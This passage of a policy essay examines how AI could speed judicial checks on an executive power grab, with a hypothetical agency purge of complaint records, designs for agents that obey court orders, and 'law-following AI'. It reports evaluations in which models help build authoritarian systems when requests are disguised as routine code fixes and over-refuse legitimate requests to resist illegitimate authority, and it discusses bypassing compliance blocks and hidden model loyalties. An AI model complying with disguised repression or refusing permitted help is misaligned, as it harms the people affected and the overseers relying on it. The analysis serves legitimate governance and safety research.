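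The humanities case gives some idea of how much time AI could save. Of the 115 days between the first notices and the injunction, 30 passed before anyone sued, the parties spent 50 on written arguments, and the judge took another 35 to rule, including the delay after *CASA*. AI might have shortened each stage. But AI could not have found ChatGPT's answers in documents the government had not handed over. An inspector with live access to DOGE's records might have found those answers before the first notice went out.

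### What courts and legislatures have tried

Courts are starting to test AI assistants. California judges are trying one, and people in court will not know whether it is reviewing their case (Mihalovich and Johnson 2026, *Jueces de California están probando un nuevo asistente judicial con inteligencia artificial*). In England, the government plans to test AI that analyses criminal case material, does legal research and identifies cases ready for trial (Scottish Legal News, *Judges to test AI assistants*). *Judges On AI* (Albright) argues from the perspective of a US federal judge that help with organising documents and drafting would leave judges more time for contested questions.

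*Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) reports that about a fifth of US state legislative staff were also using AI by the end of 2024, and that France had built a model to help its parliament deal with amendments. Neither these uses nor the court trials involve an emergency order against a government, so they are weak evidence of how many days AI would save on such an order.

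The clearest result comes from outside government, where Lawfare used Claude to find cases in which officials had disobeyed judges. This worked because outsiders could access the records, which is usually not true of an agency's internal files.

*Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) looks for AI-written text in documents from two governments as another form of outside monitoring. AI-text detectors can be very unreliable on formal writing. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that one detector flagged from 10 to 98 percent of the same court complaints, depending on its settings. Even a reliable detector would show only that officials had used AI, not whether they had broken the law.

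### Deliberation, floods of filings and shared suppliers

People accept court rulings partly because a judge has listened to both sides, thought about the case and given reasons. A judge who approves an AI draft in ten minutes has done little of this. Caputo notes that people tend to accept a computer's recommendation even when their job is to check it, and suggests recording how quickly officials approve AI recommendations and how often they reject them. Courts could keep the same records for AI-drafted rulings.

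Public trust matters especially during a power grab, because a ruling helps officials, soldiers and voters agree that the leader has crossed a line. A leader could more easily dismiss a ruling if people believed AI had written it. Courts that conceal when judges use AI would find that belief harder to counter.

Judges can avoid much of the conflict between speed and deliberation by pausing the disputed act first and deciding the case later. A short pause takes less thought than a final judgment, since the judge mainly has to compare the harm of waiting with the harm of letting the act proceed. The Maryland order adopts Justice Amy Coney Barrett's view that such a pause should give a judge time "to make an intelligent decision". This is a good reason to delay the act rather than hurry the judge, except where delay would itself be dangerous.

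AI could also overwhelm courts by making lawsuits easier to write. Stanford HAI found signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints it examined from Santa Clara County, California, up from almost none in 2022. This does not prove that AI has increased the number of lawsuits, and AI drafting may help people who cannot afford a lawyer to file sooner. But a leader's supporters could file more than a court could handle during the week it most needed to act. Automatic stays would make this worse, because each filing could also halt the action it challenged. Existing stays have some safeguards against misuse. Only a bidder with a direct economic interest can trigger the contracting stay, and a false certification in Maryland can bring penalties.

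Another risk is that courts and auditors may buy their AI from the same companies as the executive. Schneier and Sanders worry that one large company's product could dominate the judiciary. That company could influence cases about itself, and a government that is also its customer could press it to weaken the courts' service. If an agency and its auditor used the same model, both might miss the same problem. Caputo recommends contracts that allow audits and make it easy to change suppliers, as well as publicly developed AI for core government functions. Courts could also run a downloaded model on their own computers so that no supplier could switch it off, but the model could still contain a hidden loyalty from its training.

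Auditors need independence from the president as well as from suppliers. In June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter*, overruling the precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from being fired by the president. So a new audit agency inside the executive branch would be a weak check on the president, even if it had good software. The GAO is better placed because it works for Congress.

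Faster rulings also do not make officials obey. *Immigration Habeas Tracker* (Watt, 2026) documents government obstruction in immigration detention cases, where judges often rule within days. A faster ruling can still help if it reaches pilots, clerks or guards before they have acted and some of them are willing to stop. Putting an expiry date on a power has a small advantage, because once the power lapses, a bank or a state government can refuse to cooperate without waiting for a judge. An AI agent would carry on past the date unless somebody had designed it to stop.

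## AI systems that obey court rulings or refuse unlawful orders

Engineers could design an AI agent to stop when a court orders it to. The Lawfare agenda raises this possibility but offers no design. Some parts of such a design would be useful even without a power grab. In many of the detention cases that Pompilio and Wittes collected, officials missed a filing deadline. Software that read each order and acted on its deadlines could have prevented some of those failures.

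### An order to stop a records purge

Suppose the head of a federal agency unlawfully tells AI agents to delete 240,000 complaints about the agency's own conduct. The agents start at 9 a.m. on a Monday and delete 10,000 an hour. An employee warns an association of journalists, which sues at 1 p.m., and at 3 p.m. a judge issues a temporary restraining order. By then 60,000 complaints are gone. If the order sits in a lawyer's inbox until the next morning, the agents will delete every complaint. If the agents obey the order within five minutes, about 179,000 complaints will survive.

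The system first has to verify that the order is genuine. The court could attach a digital signature, a code that only the holder of the court's secret key can produce but any computer can check. The system would also check the court's public docket to confirm that the order is still in force. Someone who stole the key could forge a ruling that lets the purge resume. The agency could also cut the connection so that no order arrives. The system could pause all permanent deletion whenever it loses contact with the court, but then anyone able to disrupt the network could stop lawful work too.

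Next, the judge's order has to be turned into limits on the software. Older legal scholarship assumed that a person would translate an injunction into code, but O'Keefe and colleagues point out that current models can read ordinary legal language. Both approaches are useful here. Removing the agents' permission to delete from the complaints database requires very little interpretation and is almost certain to stop them from deleting records there. But the agency could still lose the records in other ways, such as by encrypting the files and discarding the key. A model that considers the order's purpose might catch this, though it will sometimes misread the order. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, draw a similar distinction between formally guaranteeing that a system will comply and showing only that it probably will.

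A broad reading can also cause trouble. If a privacy law requires the agency to erase some complainants' medical details by Friday, a complete block on erasure would make the agency break that law. Kolt and colleagues note that human agents sometimes have a legal duty to ask for clarification, and the system could likewise ask the judge while leaving the files alone. After *Trump v. CASA*, the order might also protect only the association's members, so the system would have to find their complaints among the others.

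At 6 p.m. an appeals court stays the order that halted the deletion. If the system reacts to the stay as quickly as it did to the order, it resumes deleting the records and erases the last complaint around noon on Tuesday, quite possibly before the Supreme Court can look at the case. A safer system would stop an irreversible act at once but wait, say, three days before restarting it. Waiting would not disobey the appeals court, because the stay allows the agency to delete the records but doesn't require it to. But the delay would restrain the government more than any judge had ordered, so Congress would probably have to authorise it.

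Orders can also conflict. If a second judge told the agency to erase some of the same files to protect somebody's privacy, the software should not choose which judge to obey. It could lock the files so that nobody could read them, and report the conflict to both courts.

The judge then needs a way to check that the deletions stopped. The system should record every instruction and deletion in a log the agency cannot edit. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for US agencies, drafted a contract clause in February 2026 that would partly meet this need. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would require suppliers to provide an audit trail that summarises the steps an AI system took. But the draft gives the government ownership of the logs, so a court would have to ask the agency for evidence against itself, as the court did in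 the humanities case.

Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* recommends classifying such logs as federal records and automatically warning a court or congressional committee about suspicious AI behaviour. A log of what the system did is better evidence than the system's explanation, which Kolt and colleagues warn may not give the real reasons for its output.

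Suppose all of this works until 9 p.m., when the agency head tells a technician to bypass the block. The technician could change the agents' instructions, install a model that ignores courts, or write a short program that deletes the files without AI. The short program is the easiest option, so a safeguard that exists only inside the AI would fail. The database needs its own lock that opens only with approval from outside the agency, perhaps from the court or the National Archives. Even that lock might not hold, because the executive owns the machines and employs the people who run them.

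O'Keefe and colleagues suggest stronger measures. Congress could declare an AI agent's official acts void unless somebody had shown before deployment that the agent followed the law. Chipmakers could build chips that run only certified agents. But voiding the deletions would not restore the complaints, and the technician's short program could run on any older computer.

Automatic compliance makes quiet disobedience harder, though it cannot make a determined leader obey. If an AI system blocked actions that a court had forbidden, officials could not easily excuse a violation by citing overwork or a strained reading of the order, because somebody would have to override the block deliberately, at a recorded time. The judge would know whom to question, and a technician told to override the block would have a good reason to refuse. A leader who plans to defy the courts will not install such a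 system, so Congress would need to require it well before a crisis, when neither party knows who will hold the presidency next.

### Acting before a court has ruled

Automatic compliance with court rulings could not have prevented the first six hours of the purge, which came before the judge ruled. O'Keefe and colleagues propose a broader design called law-following AI, which serves the person it works for only within the law and refuses illegal instructions without waiting for a judge. They would bar AI agents from sensitive government work until tests showed that the agents reliably followed the law.

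Following a court ruling is fairly simple for a law-following agent, but before there is a ruling, the agent has to work out what the law requires. If it reasons about the law independently, it might reach very unorthodox conclusions, and acting on them could destabilise the legal system. O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing for the agent to predict how a court would rule, because people already accept courts' authority to settle such questions. The prediction would have to ignore anything that could change the result without changing what is legal, such as a bribed judge, hidden evidence or an expected pardon.

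Many rules that bind the executive rarely come before a court, so it is hard to predict how a court would apply them. An AI agent that considered only what courts would do might help with secret surveillance because none of the targets could prove standing to sue.

The agent also needs to know how much legal risk to accept. O'Keefe and colleagues think it should sometimes act despite a chance that the act is illegal, but they do not say how large a chance. The answer should probably depend on whether a court could undo the act. Let *p* be the chance that a court would find it unlawful, *H* the harm from going ahead with an unlawful act, and *D* the cost of delaying a lawful one. Pausing is better when

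*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *D*

Suppose delay does 5 units of harm. If wrongly deleting the complaints would do 95 units, the agent should pause whenever the chance of illegality is above 5 percent. If wrongly suspending a payment that a court could easily restore would do only 5 units, the agent should pause only when that chance is above 50 percent.

Presidents can also influence what an agent treats as lawful by issuing interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch, usually through the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require AI agents to reject such an interpretation. If agents accepted every such interpretation, a leader who wanted to delete the complaints would need only a cooperative lawyer. A court order largely removes this problem for the case it decides, because the government must obey it even if its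 own lawyers disagree.

If every government AI agent followed the latest ruling, one district judge could change how all of them behaved, and a mistaken ruling could do far more harm than it does today. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving such cases to a panel of district judges chosen at random from around the country. Congress already requires three-judge panels for certain election cases. Assembling a panel takes time, so a single judge would still need the power to order a short pause.

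Law-following AI is also only as good as the law. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that in an autocracy it could become a tool of repression. It would do little to stop a leader who takes power gradually by changing the law. In Prussia in 1932, for example, a police force of law-following machines would have worked for Papen's commissioner, because the constitutional court left the commissioner in charge of the police.

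### Refusal compared with a court order

| | Court order | Model refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Hours to months after somebody sues | Seconds, before the act begins |
| Authority | The law gives judges power to bind the government | Depends on the developer's choices, unless a law requires the refusal |
| Errors | A higher court can correct them | Every copy of the model may repeat them |
| Control | Judges, whom a president cannot simply dismiss | Whoever trains the model or writes its instructions |
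| Enforcement | Other people must carry it out | None needed for that model, but the leader can use another |

The strongest argument for AI systems that refuse unlawful orders is that they can refuse before a court has time to act. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prisoner who needs a daily medicine to avoid permanent damage to his eyesight. To punish him for disrespecting a guard, the warden forges a doctor's note with instructions for the pharmacist to withhold it. The prisoner's lawyer cannot call back until the next day, which is too late for a restraining order to save his sight. An AI agent running the prison could refuse to send the instructions, even though a court would be no faster.

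An AI system's refusal has much less effect on other people than a court ruling. A court publishes its reasons, and its order can bind officials who were never in the courtroom. When a model declines a request, perhaps only the person who made it will know, and the leader can then ask a different model or give the task to a loyal employee. A refusal would have more effect if the system also reported it to somebody outside the agency.

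A company leader who controls a model's training could remove its refusals of unlawful orders before anyone else used it. Forethought recommends that AI systems used for AI research refuse to help insert secret loyalties into other models. Such refusals could stop an executive who needs AI to do this work, unless someone has already corrupted that AI.

### How well models judge authority

Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that models recognise openly unlawful requests much better than disguised ones. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment in which Mavi, Găitan and Coronado gave eight models 322 prompts seeking violations of the laws of war, such as advice on targeting civilians. Most models refused more than 90 percent of the prompts, and the best refused over 98 percent, but the paper calls these refusals fragile. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025)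 notes that real conflicts include grey areas as well as clear violations.

Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* tested requests closer to a power grab. In March 2026 he gave five leading models 138 scenarios based on the methods of past authoritarian governments, at six levels of difficulty. At the easiest level he asked directly for help, for example with a system to identify protest organisers by facial recognition. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted all of these direct requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most, Grok 4 complied with half, and DeepSeek V3.2 complied with nearly 80 percent.

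At the hardest level, Hall asked for routine changes to software whose code made its authoritarian purpose obvious. All five models complied almost every time. GPT-5.4 fixed a bug in a social credit database, and Claude Opus 4.6 added logging to a system that gave worse answers to a company's critics. In one rare refusal, Claude would not improve code for targeting political dissidents. Other AI models scored the responses, and Hall had not yet checked a sample against human judgments. But the difference between the easiest and hardest levels is too large for scoring errors to explain easily. The agency head in the records example would therefore not need to mention complaints or courts, and could just ask the model to "clear old entries from this table."

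*Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested whether models help people resist authority that does not deserve obedience. The researchers used an AI model to write 1,290 requests for help in breaking a rule. Some of the rules were fair and properly applied. The others came from an illegitimate authority, were unjust or absurd, were applied unfairly, or allowed for a justified exception. The rules came from 19 kinds of authority, including governments, military commanders and landlords. The researchers sent the requests to 18 model versions from seven families, and another model judged whether each answer gave advice the person could use. Two human reviewers agreed closely with its judgments on a sample of 200.

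The models helped with 4.2 percent of requests to break fair rules and 24.6 percent of other rule-breaking requests. They helped most often when the authority was illegitimate, in 32.9 percent of cases. They therefore distinguished between good and bad authority to some extent, but still gave no usable help in about two thirds of the cases involving an illegitimate one. The danger of the information requested explains only part of this, because the models also refused 59.6 percent of requests that needed no dangerous knowledge.

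The models often discussed whether a rule deserved obedience but still declined to help. Grok 4 helped with 58 percent of requests to break bad rules, the most of any model, but also with 33.5 percent of requests to break fair ones. Pattison and colleagues conclude that it was more permissive, not better at telling bad rules from fair ones. The study included only obvious injustices, so the models might well do worse on disputed cases, which are common when a leader claims emergency powers.

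Refusing to help somebody evade a rule is different from helping a leader enforce it, but both matter in a power grab. For example, a clerk might ask an AI model how to save records that an illegitimate boss has ordered destroyed, and be refused. According to the Philosophy of Computing Newsletter's *Blind Refusal*, a follow-up study found models similarly reluctant to help people evade authoritarian acts like those in Hall's scenarios. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* also found that the ten commercial models it tested were more than twice as likely to refuse to criticise repressive leaders and governments as to refuse to criticise other leaders and governments.

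Hall and Pattison's group both tested models without the instructions an agency would normally add, and companies have since released more capable models. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), which is closer to office work, gives AI agents 600 harmless requests in areas such as data and consumer protection and checks whether their actions would break EU law. None of these tests shows an agent a court order and then has its operator tell it to carry on despite it. An agency should run that test before it lets AI agents delete records.

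### Whether AI should wait for the courts

Courts and legislatures have a much better claim than AI companies to decide what a government may do. Voters can replace legislators, and judges explain their decisions in public, while a few companies decide what their models refuse. Hall reports that during the dispute over Anthropic's limits on military use, Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, called them an attempt to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Hall adds that a model often lacks the context to tell repression from ordinary administration. A request to streamline content moderation could be either. If models refused a wide range of orders, the company leaders who control their training would also gain power over the government.

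GSA's draft clause reflected this view. Under it, an AI system "must not refuse" to produce output because of its supplier's "discretionary policies". The law firm Baker Botts, in *GSA's New AI Clause*, describes the clause as turning the Pentagon's demand to Anthropic into a standard term for every supplier. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the agency incorporated some public comments before issuing the clause. Robles (2026), in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*, reports that the final version took effect on October 19 with some changes that industry groups had requested. The draft wording would arguably have allowed law-following AI, because a refusal that a statute or a judge requires is not at the supplier's discretion.

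An AI system's refusal could delay an unlawful act until a court, legislature or inspector learns of it, as human officials' refusals sometimes do now. Officials have never had to wait for a court ruling before refusing. O'Keefe and colleagues note that soldiers have a duty to disobey some unlawful orders, even from the president, and that civil servants have some right to refuse them. Replacing these people with AI that always obeys orders would strengthen the executive by removing a check that the law already provides.

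This is a good reason to let AI systems refuse some orders, but not to let them make the final decision. An agent could decline only acts that are hard to undo and probably unlawful, report the refusal to a court, and then follow the court's decision. This would work like an automatic stay that the AI system triggers. A mistaken refusal would usually delay the government by a few days, though in a real emergency officials would need a faster route, such as a judge on call. Forethought suggests an even narrower minimum, under which government AI must not help undermine the constitutional order, but acknowledges that it would be hard to tell when a request does that.

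The arrangement works badly if the leader already controls the court. The agent would then delete the complaints after a short delay, unless it rejected the court's decision and so claimed an authority that nobody had given it. The delay might still let legislators and journalists learn of the purge in time to copy records.
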